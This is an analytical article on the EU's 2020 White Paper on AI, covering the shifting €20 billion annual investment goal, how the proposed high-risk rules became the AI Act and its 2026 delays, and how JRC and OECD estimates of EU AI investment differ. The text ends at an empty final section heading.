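# The EU's 2020 White Paper on AI and its goal of €20 billion of investment a year

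## What the White Paper promised and what the €20 billion goal says

The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020 by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is a policy document on how the EU should promote and regulate AI. Half of it is a plan to build up AI research, skills and business in Europe, and the other half outlines legal rules for risky uses of AI, which led to the EU's AI Act. The paper also restates a 2018 goal that public and private investors together should put more than €20 billion a year into AI in the EU during the 2020s. The goal has no legal force, and the Commission has worded it differently almost every time, so whether the EU met it depends partly on which version is used.

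### Why the Commission wrote it

A White Paper sets out proposals for EU action in one area, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It is not a law or a draft law. It is meant to open a debate with the public, interested groups, the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit), and to reach a political consensus. The Commission asked for comments on the AI White Paper by 19 May 2020. According to its *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the consultation ran into June.

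The White Paper's timing goes back to a campaign promise. In *Political Guidelines*, her 2019 programme as candidate for Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. Her Commission took office on 1 December 2019 (European Business Review, *A Union that strives for more*, 2020), so the White Paper came out on day 81. It met the deadline but was not legislation, and the draft law followed 14 months later, on 21 April 2021.

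There was also a practical worry that companies selling AI across the EU could face different rules in each country, because some countries had started to act alone. Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", Malta had a voluntary certification system, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban.

The White Paper proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", neither of which covered military AI. The first meant funding research, training specialists, and helping small companies and public bodies that want to use AI. The second meant binding requirements for high-risk AI, including a check before a system goes on sale. The Commission linked the two by claiming, without citing a study, that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, alongside a lack of investment and skills. If that is right, good rules would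 increase adoption, and investment would follow.

### The 2016 starting figures

The Commission compared AI investment across regions in 2016 to show how far behind Europe was. By its figures, Europe invested €3.2 billion, while North America invested around €12.1 billion, almost four times as much, and Asia invested €6.5 billion, about twice as much.

The numbers come from the McKinsey Global Institute's *10 imperatives for Europe in the age of AI and automation*, a briefing note for a 2017 summit of EU leaders in Tallinn. McKinsey's estimates were ranges, which the Commission had printed in full in the EU's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018): €2.4–3.2 billion for Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion for Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion for North America. For the White Paper, the Commission took the top of Europe's range and the bottom of the other two. If one compares low with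 low and high with high, North America was ahead of Europe by a factor of five to six and Asia by a factor of about three. The White Paper therefore understates the gap it was meant to highlight, which looks more like carelessness than spin.

It is also unclear what the numbers measure. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission called them private investment. The White Paper uses them to illustrate a sentence about "public and private investment" in research and innovation. Invyo's *10 imperatives for Europe in the age of AI by McKinsey*, a summary of the report, gives the original dollar figures ($3–4 billion for Europe, $8–12 billion for Asia, $15–23 billion for North America) under a third label, "external AI investment". The figures are good enough to show that Europe trailed badly, but not to serve as a baseline for measuring progress towards €20 billion.

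### The six actions and the lighthouse

The excellence half of the White Paper contains six numbered actions. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) takes stock of them and is itself the result of the first action.

1. Revise the Coordinated Plan, the joint AI plan that the Commission and the member states had drawn up in December 2018, by the end of 2020. The European Commission published the revision on 21 April 2021, almost four months late.
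2. Create centres for excellent research and for testing. By April 2021 the Commission had committed €50 million over four years to link existing research centres, through four networks and a fifth project to coordinate them. The testing sites, where developers can try out products in realistic conditions, were still on paper, with the first calls for proposals due in 2021 and 2022.
3. Set up networks of leading universities that would attract the best professors and offer world-leading master's programmes. At the end of 2020 the Commission awarded grants to four networks to design and run such programmes. The grants came to €6.5 million in total, or about €1.6 million per network, which will not have tempted many professors away from California.
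4. Make sure that every member state has at least one digital innovation hub (an advice and testing centre for small companies) with strong AI expertise, and launch a €100 million pilot scheme to buy stakes in young AI companies. The hubs were waiting for a selection round in 2021 and 2022. The pilot did get going: by October 2020 the first six funds it backed had raised €700 million, though for blockchain companies as well as AI ones.
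5. Found a public-private partnership for AI, data and robotics, in which companies help to set the research agenda and pay part of the cost. In April 2021 the Commission expected the partners to sign that same month.
6. Get public bodies to use AI, through talks with healthcare, rural administrations and public service operators and then an "Adopt AI" programme to help them buy it. The Commission was still developing the programme in April 2021 and planned to launch it that year.

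After 14 months the Commission had a late plan, some research networks, a few master's programmes and a working investment scheme. Most of the rest was still only scheduled. Part of the reason is that Actions 2, 3 and 4 depended on the Digital Europe Programme, a new funding line in the EU budget for 2021–2027. Negotiators agreed its legal text only on 15 December 2020, and four months later it had still not appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

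Some of the actions were also not new. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the original version of the joint plan, had already announced both the new partnership and the €100 million for AI and blockchain start-ups.

The boldest idea in this half, a "lighthouse centre" of research, innovation and expertise, has no action number. The centre would coordinate Europe's other research centres and draw talent from all over the world. The Commission wrote that Europe could not continue with scattered centres, "with none reaching the scale necessary" to compete with the world's leading institutes. The 2021 revision kept the lighthouse name but replaced the single centre with an alliance of research organisations, which would have a common roadmap and build on the existing networks. The Commission now described the lighthouse as "distributed" and argued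 that Europe's diversity would stimulate healthy competition and not fragmentation. That may be true, but it is close to the opposite of the original diagnosis. Governments can agree on a network much more easily than on a single site, because none of them has to see the money go to another country, but a network does little about scale.

### The technology forecasts

The White Paper is optimistic because the Commission expected much of the next wave of data to come from industry, business and the public sector, where it thought Europe was strong. European firms made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. According to the consultancy Capgemini, over half of Europe's top manufacturers used AI somewhere in their operations, compared with 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. The Commission conceded that Europe was weak in consumer apps and online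 platforms, and therefore short of the data they collect.

The market researcher IDC forecast that the volume of data would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025, or about 27% a year (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The expected change in where computing takes place mattered more to the argument. In 2020, the Commission wrote, 80% of data processing and analysis in the cloud took place in data centres and other central facilities. The other 20% took place in connected objects such as cars and factory robots, or in computers close to the user (edge computing). These proportions were "set to change markedly" by 2025, the Commission wrote, citing a 2017 publication by the consultancy Gartner.

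This forecast gives a direction and a date but no number, so hardly any statistic could refute it. For AI, though, the direction was wrong where it mattered most. Large general models came to dominate the field. They can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost anything, and training them and serving them to millions of people takes very large data centres. Small models do run on phones and in cars, but most of the money and progress went elsewhere.

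The Commission also had hopes for quantum computers and for "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the structure of the brain and which it thought could improve energy efficiency by several orders of magnitude. At the end of 2026, mainstream AI uses neither and runs on graphics processors and similar chips.

The White Paper does not mention large general models. It treats AI as a product with one job, such as software that steers a car, sorts job applicants or recognises a face. The proposed rules reflected this view by sorting AI by sector and intended use. The omission is easy to criticise in hindsight, because OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that made many people take notice, came out a few months after the White Paper. By April 2021, however, the Commission had seen the trend. In a footnote to the revised plan, it noted that the largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters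 (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, an increase of more than 1,500-fold. In the main text, the Commission gave a "special role" to a testing site for edge AI.

### One goal, many wordings

The €20 billion figure first appeared in the April 2018 strategy. The Commission estimated that public and private research and development (R&D) on AI in the EU had come to €4–5 billion in 2017. It based this estimate on its own R&D budget for information and communication technologies, about 13% of which had gone to AI since 2014, and assumed a similar share for governments and companies. It then wrote that the EU should increase "this investment" to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and aim for more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

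Since "this investment" was a yearly sum, the sentence taken literally asks for a fourfold or fivefold jump in three years. The next passage shows that the Commission meant something much milder: around €7 billion a year, which over 2018, 2019 and 2020 adds up to a little more than €20 billion. Even the €7 billion was conditional. The Commission was raising its own AI research spending by around 70%, and it assumed that member states and companies would make similar efforts. (Add 70% to €4–5 billion and you get €6.8–8.5 billion.)

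*Artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's press release for the strategy, immediately made this less clear. In it, the Commission called for the EU to increase investment in AI research and innovation *by* at least €20 billion up to the end of 2020. If "by" means on top of the existing €4–5 billion a year, the three-year total would be €32–35 billion. But Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president responsible, says in the same release only that "we need to invest at least €20 billion by the end of 2020".

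The December 2018 plan clarified that the figure for 2018–2020 was at least €20 billion in total. After 2020, the European Commission wrote, investment would increase "progressively" to €20 billion a year during the next decade. But its press release that day, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), promised more than €20 billion a year over the whole decade. Its accompanying factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, gives a flat €20 billion a year after 2020.

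In the White Paper, the Commission adopted the more ambitious version of the goal, to attract "over €20 billion" of total investment a year over the next decade, citing the 2018 strategy in a footnote. This wording reached the public, and The Irish Times' *EU presents new plans for AI and data* reported it as an attempt to catch up with the United States and China. The White Paper omitted the three-year target for 2018–2020, although ten months of that period remained. The Commission reported that the EU's own funding for AI research and innovation had risen to €1.5 billion over the previous three years, but it gave no total for public and private investment in 2018 or 2019.

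Three months later, the European Commission's *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy* (2020), a factsheet from May 2020, gave the aim as €20 billion a year by the end of 2020. This combines the deadline of the first target with the amount of the second, and is probably a slip. In April 2021, the Commission returned to the softer goal of gradually increasing investment to €20 billion a year "over the course of this decade". Commission slides by Killian Gross on the revised plan give €20 billion a year as the target.

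| Document | Up to the end of 2020 | After 2020 | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, April 2018 | at least €20 billion, at about €7 billion a year | more than €20 billion a year | R&D, to judge by the baseline |
| Press release, April 2018 | an increase of at least €20 billion | no figure | research and innovation |
| Coordinated Plan, December 2018 | at least €20 billion in total, 2018–2020 | progressive rise to €20 billion a year | public and private investment |
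| Press release, December 2018 | at least €20 billion "from now" | more than €20 billion a year | research and innovation |
| Factsheet, December 2018 | €20 billion in total, 2018–2020 | €20 billion a year | public and private investment |
| White Paper, February 2020 | no figure | over €20 billion a year | "total investment" |
| Factsheet, May 2020 | €20 billion a year by the end of 2020 | no figure | "total investment" |
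| Revised plan, April 2021 | no figure | gradual rise to €20 billion a year | public and private investment |

The White Paper's goal of "over €20 billion a year" adds up to more than €200 billion if met every year from 2021 to 2030. The 2021 wording, "a gradual rise to €20 billion a year", adds up to about €140 billion, assuming a straight-line climb from €7 billion in 2020 to €20 billion in 2030. Read strictly, the White Paper's goal is missed if investment falls below €20 billion in any single year, which could have happened as early as 2021, whereas the later goal cannot be declared missed until the decade is over.

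The goal's scope matters even more than its timing. The 2017 baseline of €4–5 billion covered only R&D, and both 2018 press releases refer to research and innovation. By 2020 the wording was "total investment", in a passage about research, innovation and deployment. Deployment can include software licences, computers, staff training and consultants, and a total that counts these will reach €20 billion much sooner than one that counts only R&D. The Commission widened the wording without raising the target or recalculating the baseline, so later estimates of all AI spending are not comparable with the 2017 figure.

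The United Kingdom, one of only five member states with a dedicated AI strategy at the end of 2018, left the EU on 31 January 2020, 19 days before the White Paper came out. The goal stayed at €20 billion, which made it somewhat harder to reach without the UK. Inflation makes it easier to reach, because no version of the goal is adjusted for rising prices, and €20 billion will buy less in 2030 than it did in 2018.

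The White Paper does not say who would count the investment, and mentions only "regular monitoring and review" of the Coordinated Plan. The 2018 version of that plan is more specific. In it, the Commission and the member states undertook to identify "relevant investment parameters" during 2019 and to monitor progress every year, with help from AI Watch, a project of the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. They had therefore set the amount before deciding what would count towards it.

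## The proposed rules and the AI Act that followed

Most of the rules the White Paper outlined for high-risk AI are now EU law, but almost none of them apply yet. The AI Act of 2024 kept the proposed requirements but replaced the test for deciding which AI is high-risk. In July 2026, six days before the main duties were to take effect, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the parts of the Act that companies already have to follow were not in the White Paper.

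### The test for high-risk AI

The Commission wanted special rules only for AI that could do serious harm, and existing law would continue to cover the rest. In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed to treat an application as high-risk if it met two conditions at once:

1. It belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector (courts, border control, social security and employment services, for example). The law would contain a complete list of these sectors.
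2. The particular use is itself likely to create significant risks. It might cause death, injury or serious damage, affect someone's legal rights, or have effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The obvious weakness of listing sectors is that it misses dangerous uses in unlisted ones. The Commission evidently saw this, because it added exceptions that would count as high-risk in any sector: AI used for recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance in public, for instance by their faces) and other intrusive surveillance. It also considered adding uses that affect consumer rights. The exceptions were in effect a short list of risky uses, and the AI Act later made listing such uses the general rule.

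### Requirements, checks and a label

High-risk AI would have to meet six kinds of requirement:

1. **Training data.** The data must be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to prevent illegal discrimination. Developers must also protect privacy.
2. **Records.** Developers keep a description of the data, of how they chose it, and of their programming and training methods. In justified cases they keep the data itself.
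3. **Information.** Buyers learn what the system is for, how accurate it should be and where its limits lie. People must also know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.
4. **Robustness and accuracy.** Results must be reproducible, and the system must cope with errors and resist attacks.
5. **Human oversight.** This could mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect (refusing a social security benefit) or can review it afterwards (refusing a credit card). It could also mean a stop button in a driverless car, or a built-in limit that halts the car in poor visibility.
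6. **Remote biometric identification.** The Commission pointed out that data protection law already allowed this only where justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. It proposed a "broad European debate" on when, if ever, to allow it in public places.

A high-risk system would have to pass a conformity assessment before it went on sale, which could include testing, inspection, certification and checks of the algorithms and training data. Member states could assign these assessments to notified bodies, the independent organisations that already test products such as medical devices. Systems that keep learning might need repeated checks, and companies from outside the EU would have to meet the same requirements. Makers of other AI could choose to follow similar rules in return for a quality label, and the rules would become binding once they used it.

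### What the consultation showed

The European Commission collected comments on the White Paper until 14 June 2020 and received more than 1,200 responses. According to *EU White Paper on AI*, a review by the law firm Stephens Scown, 31% came from EU citizens, 29% from companies and business associations, 13% from research institutions and 11% from NGOs. Respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of European opinion.

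Science Business reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new law, 33% thought changes to existing laws could be enough, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Ninety percent rated possible breaches of fundamental rights an important or very important concern, and 87% said the same of discrimination.

Opinions on scope were much more divided. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, reports that 42.5% favoured limiting new duties to high-risk AI and 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. Among businesses, 54.6% favoured the limit. A company that wants no new law can still prefer a narrow one to a broad one, so Science Business was wrong to infer from this figure that a slim majority of companies wanted new legislation.

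### The objections and the Commission's answers

The most common complaint in the longer submissions concerned the definition of high-risk AI. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 408 position papers and found at least 74 that called the definition unclear or in need of improvement. Many respondents thought two levels of risk were too few. Some found the definition too broad and others too narrow. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, also wanted a revision, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. The Commission responded in its April 2021 proposal, which dropped the sector test, listed risky uses and products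 instead, and added further levels of risk. CIPL (2021), a privacy think tank, welcomed the decision to regulate high-risk uses rather than "entire sectors".

The Commission gave less ground on training data. Renda and colleagues record objections that nobody can test every scenario or build a completely unbiased dataset, and that regulators should look at a system's outputs. Others feared that they would have to retrain global systems on European data alone. The White Paper mentioned retraining failed systems "in the EU", but not with European data only. Despite the objections, the 2021 proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete". The final Act required this only "to the best extent possible".

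Respondents also pointed to a conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. To check whether a system discriminates by ethnicity, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR makes hard to collect. The Act therefore lets providers of high-risk AI process such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to other AI and to organisations that use it.

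Industry complained more broadly about the regulatory burden. appliedAI (2020), a German initiative promoting AI use, called for rules only "when needed" and warned against focusing too much on risk. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the technology industry's federation, welcomed the White Paper but asked for a balanced framework. In October 2020, fourteen member states led by Denmark also urged the Commission to favour soft law and keep the high-risk category small. The Commission still proposed binding law, but it limited most duties to high-risk AI and let most providers of listed uses assess their own systems.

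The cost estimates suggest that the burden would fall unevenly. For an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, Renda and colleagues estimate that complying with the first five requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, before subtracting the cost of what companies would do anyway. Certification by an outside body would add €16,800–23,000. If a company instead had to set up a quality management system from scratch, it would pay €193,000–330,000 upfront and €71,400 a year after that. A large firm can spread this cost over many products, but a start-up with one such product would pay more for the system than for developing the product. The estimates exclude legal and consulting fees.

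Of the 408 papers, at least 52 discussed the voluntary label. At least 21 expressed scepticism, citing an expected burden on small companies or doubts that the label would work, and at least eight supported it. The Commission replaced the label with voluntary codes of conduct.

Civil-rights groups thought the outline was too weak. The journalist Samuel Stolton reported that the campaign group Access Now renewed its call for explicit bans on certain technologies. Other NGOs, in partly coordinated responses, asked for fundamental rights assessments before use and for independent external checks. The Commission's 2021 proposal included four bans but no separate rights assessment, and it did not require outside checks for most listed uses. The European Parliament later secured a requirement for public bodies and some private services to carry out a rights assessment.

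### The facial recognition ban that disappeared

A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 raised the possibility of a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition in public places, for both public and private users, to give regulators time to work out how to assess the risks. The draft called this a far-reaching measure and said it would be preferable to rely on the GDPR. The published version dropped the ban and kept only the debate and the automatic high-risk status.

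The AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people, preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects of serious crimes. Unlike the temporary ban in the draft White Paper, this prohibition is permanent, but it covers much less. It does not apply to private companies or police searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk and allows under conditions.

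### From the outline to the Act

The Act has two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for AI that is a product already covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, where that law requires an outside check. A surgical robot is an example. The second is a list of uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* mentions exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. During the negotiations, lawmakers added an exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, provided that the provider documents why. The exemption retains something like the White Paper's second condition.

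| | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | listed sector and risky use, plus exceptions | regulated products and listed uses | the same, with an exemption for low-risk cases |
| Requirements | six kinds | the first five kept, risk management added | the same, plus rights assessments by some users |
| Prior check | conformity assessment, possibly by notified bodies | self-assessment for most listed uses | the same |
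| Bans | none | four | eight |
| Other AI | voluntary label | voluntary codes, some transparency duties | the same |
| General-purpose models | no rules | no rules | duties for all, more for the most powerful |
| Foreign companies | same duties | same duties | same duties |

The White Paper suggested that outside bodies might assess high-risk AI in general, but of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. This is a large concession to industry. It also reduces the demand for qualified notified bodies, which Renda and colleagues found were "in extremely short supply".

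The largest addition to the 2021 proposal concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The proposal had no rules for them, and lawmakers added some after the models became prominent. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

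Two of the White Paper's own examples show how much the change of test matters:

- **A hospital appointment scheduler.** Healthcare would be a listed sector, but the Commission wrote that a flaw in the schedule would normally not justify legislation, so the scheduler fails the second condition. It normally falls outside the Act's high-risk category too, because it is neither a safety component nor a listed use. The 2026 amendment makes this clearer by excluding systems that serve only efficiency or convenience from the definition of a safety function. If the hospital also used the software to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would become high-risk, because the Act lists emergency triage.
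- **A recruitment tool.** Suppose a clothing retailer uses software to rank job applicants. Retail is an unlikely candidate for the sector list, so under the two-part test alone the tool would escape, and only the White Paper's special exception catches it. Under the Act, it is high-risk simply because recruitment is on the list. It cannot use the exemption either, since ranking applicants involves profiling them.

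The results are the same under the White Paper and the AI Act, but the Act is easier to apply because nobody has to decide first which sector a company belongs to.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages up to August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and two other laws, changed this timetable. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

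| Duty | Start | In the White Paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans | February 2025 | no |
| Measures to teach staff about AI | February 2025 | no |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | no |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | yes |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026; December 2026 for systems already on sale | no |
| Ninth ban, on "nudification" and child abuse material | December 2026 | no |
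| High-risk duties for listed uses | December 2027 (was August 2026) | yes |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | August 2028 (was August 2027) | yes |

The official reason for the delay is that the national authorities and the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were not ready in time. The European Union wrote that this made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still new drafts in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

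Some high-risk systems may never have to meet the new requirements. A company that sells the first unit of a system before the new deadline can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could exempt the retailer's recruitment tool. Because developers update software often, the scope of the exemption will depend heavily on how strictly authorities interpret "significantly".

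The omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

Some of the changes make the law stricter. A ban on AI that creates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The fine for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers over them since August 2026. The changes also give it authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own models and over AI inside very large online platforms. The White Paper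 had proposed little more than cooperation between national authorities.

### The liability reforms

The White Paper also addressed liability for harm caused by AI. Under EU law, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product, but the victim of a driverless car crash may struggle to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage. The Commission suggested revising the Product Liability Directive and possibly harmonising national rules, including by easing the burden of proof. According to Wahl, 60.7% of respondents to the consultation supported the revision and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI.

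In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission scheduled the liability rules for late 2021 or early 2022. It published two proposals in September 2022. The first became the Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and will leave people injured by faulty AI products better off than in 2020. The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims under national fault-based rules, for example for a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims of discrimination still depend on national law.

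### Did rules create trust, and trust adoption?

The Commission's argument that regulation would increase adoption rests on two separate claims, that rules create trust and that trust drives adoption.

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 8% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in both 2021 and 2023, rising to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The rules can hardly explain this rise, because the high-risk duties had not started and the first bans came only in February 2025. A simpler explanation is that chatbots and similar tools had become useful and cheap. The rules also don't explain why 42% of companies in Denmark used AI in 2025 but only about 5% in Romania, since the same EU law covers both countries.

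A lack of trust does not seem to have held back the use of AI either. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries they had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, people had become less trusting as use increased.

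Some evidence supports the Commission's view. In the same line of research, people who trust AI more also use it more, and people who consider the legal safeguards adequate tend to trust it more. These are correlations, and enthusiasm for AI could explain the trust, the use and the confidence in the safeguards. Trust may also matter more for a medical diagnosis than for help with an email, and the rules for the most sensitive uses have not yet had a chance to work.

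The Commission also expected companies to benefit from legal certainty, but so far they have had little of it. They have had to prepare for duties without finished standards, and the deadline has since moved. SHERPA (2020), a research consortium on the ethics of AI, had advised the Commission to be cautious with the word "trust" and to make protection from harm the primary objective. On the evidence so far, protection from harm is the better argument for the Act, since preventing unfair hiring or unsafe machines is worthwhile even if it does not increase adoption.

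## Estimating total AI investment in the EU

Official estimates put EU investment in AI at €12.7–16 billion in 2020 and €257 billion in 2023. The first figure is below the €20 billion goal, and the second is almost 13 times that goal. Both are based on assumptions about how much ordinary spending on software, staff and research counts as AI, not on a total of actual AI purchases. Most of the increase comes from a difference in those assumptions, although spending also grew.

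### How the estimates work

The national accounts, the official statistics of a country's output, spending and investment, do not yet list AI separately. Both estimates therefore use a two-step method that Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) developed for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*.

The first step is to collect what the whole economy spends on ten items in four groups:

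- **Skills:** the pay of ICT (information and communication technology) specialists and university teachers, and staff training.
- **R&D.**
- **Data and equipment:** software and databases, computers, and telecommunications equipment.
- **Intangibles:** brands, design and "organisational capital", which is a company's knowledge of how to run itself.

In the second step, the JRC multiplies each item by an AI intensity coefficient, the share of that spending it attributes to AI. In 2018, for example, the EU (then including the UK) spent €387 billion on software, computers and telecommunications equipment. About 0.6% of the world's ICT patents concerned AI, so the JRC counted that share of the spending, or €2.4 billion, as AI investment.

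Using patents this way assumes that companies buy AI in proportion to its share of the products on offer, and that this share matches AI's share of patents. Nepelski and Sobolewski call both assumptions "certainly quite strong". If hype leads companies to spend more on AI than its share of products suggests, for instance, the method will underestimate their spending.

The list of items is long because the researchers reasonably see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which pays off only when companies retrain staff and reorganise around it. The estimates therefore follow the broadest reading of the €20 billion goal and cover far more than the R&D in the Commission's 2017 baseline.

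### The Joint Research Centre's estimates

The Joint Research Centre (2020) published its first estimate on 12 May, twelve weeks after the White Paper. Two more editions followed, and each changed the estimate.

| Edition | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Projection for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (including the UK) | €7.0–8.4 billion | – | – | – |
| 2021 | about €6 billion* | €7.9–9.0 billion | – | €22.4 billion |
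| 2022 | €7.4–8.2 billion* | €10.6–12.5 billion* | €12.7–16 billion | over €30 billion |

*Calculated from the growth rates or percentages of the goal in that edition.*

In the latest edition, published in *AI Watch*, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated that investment in 2020 reached 64–80% of the goal, up from 37–41% in 2018. The private sector accounted for 67% of the 2020 total. Growth slowed from 43–51% in 2019 to 20–28% in 2020, which they blamed on the pandemic.

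The estimate for 2019 rose by more than a third from one edition to the next, mostly because of R&D. The JRC had previously used only AI's share of patents to estimate AI research, but many AI methods cannot be patented, so Evas and colleagues averaged the patent-based estimate with one based on AI's share of scientific publications. This change was sensible, but it raised the upper estimate of AI research in 2019 from about €0.9 billion to about €3.9 billion, which shows how much the total can depend on one coefficient.

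The projections for 2025 were simple extrapolations. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2021) reported growth of 39% in 2019 and projected €22.4 billion if a "similar level of growth" continued. Growth of 39% a year would have led to €57–65 billion, so the JRC probably meant a similar increase in euros each year. The later projection of over €30 billion matches the lower estimate for 2020 growing by 20% a year. At that rate, investment would have passed €20 billion in 2022 or 2023. The JRC never checked whether it did, because the European Commission's *AI Watch* project, which produced the estimates, ended in 2022.

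### The OECD's €257 billion

The next official estimate came from the OECD, in collaboration with the Commission's AI Office. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) put AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220–294 billion. About two-thirds of this was pay for AI specialists (€101 billion) and spending on software and databases (€67 billion). R&D added €33 billion.

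The private sector accounts for 73% of the estimated total. The estimate includes all of public administration, education and health in the public sector, so a private clinic's AI software counts as public investment.

The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, a blog post about the paper, says the goal was "largely met" in 2023, which is a strange description of a result nearly 13 times the target. Either the goal was far too easy or the OECD measured something other than what the goal covered.

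The number is likely to stay in use. The OECD cites the paper's findings on the investment target in its review of how member states have carried out the Coordinated Plan. The European Commission plans to use the method in its AI Observatory, a new monitoring platform.

### Where the jump comes from

The OECD used the JRC's two steps and the same ten items, but its coefficients are mostly much higher.

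| Spending | Stand-in for AI's share | JRC, 2022 | OECD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, computers, telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| Pay of ICT specialists | AI specialists among ICT specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| Training and intangibles | AI patents among all patents | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| R&D | AI patents among a country's patents, averaged with AI's share of publications | 1.36% (patents) | 3.1% (patents) |
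| Pay of university teachers | AI programmes among all programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% |

*The OECD figures are averages across countries. The JRC figures in the first and third rows are worldwide shares.*

An original calculation for France, which appears in neither study, shows how much this changes the result. The OECD estimates that France spent €18.9 billion on AI software in 2023, using a French patent ratio of 0.207. Dividing €18.9 billion by 0.207 gives total software spending of about €91 billion. Applying the JRC's 1.31% to that total gives about €1.2 billion for AI, so the OECD's estimate is almost 16 times as large.

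The same calculation for the 24 countries with a patent ratio above zero gives about €309 billion of software spending. The OECD counts €67 billion of this as AI, while applying the JRC's share would give €4 billion.

The OECD counts €101 billion of ICT specialists' pay as AI investment, out of a total of about €640 billion (calculated by dividing each country's AI pay by its AI share). At the JRC's average AI share of 1.05%, the figure would be under €7 billion. The estimates differ because the two define AI specialists differently. The JRC used the number of recent graduates from AI programmes, while the OECD used the number of places on university programmes "with AI content" in 2020–21, although a student who takes a module on machine learning may never work on AI.

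The JRC's coefficients reduce these two items from a combined €168 billion to about €11 billion. They also reduce most of the others, bringing the total for 2023 to around €20 billion. This estimate is rough because it uses average shares where the JRC had national ones, and it is too close to the goal to say with confidence whether the EU met it.

The underlying spending across all ten items grew much less, by about 30%, from €1.95 trillion in 2018 to a little over €2.5 trillion in 2023, even though the UK had left the EU. The share counted as AI rose from 0.4% to about 10%.

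The JRC's coefficients rely on patent shares averaged over 2010–2018 or even longer periods, so they are probably too low for 2023. But the OECD's coefficients look much too high. They imply that more than a fifth of software spending in 2023 went to AI, even though only about 8% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI that year. Large companies buy most of the software and use AI more often, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

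### Odd results in the OECD figures

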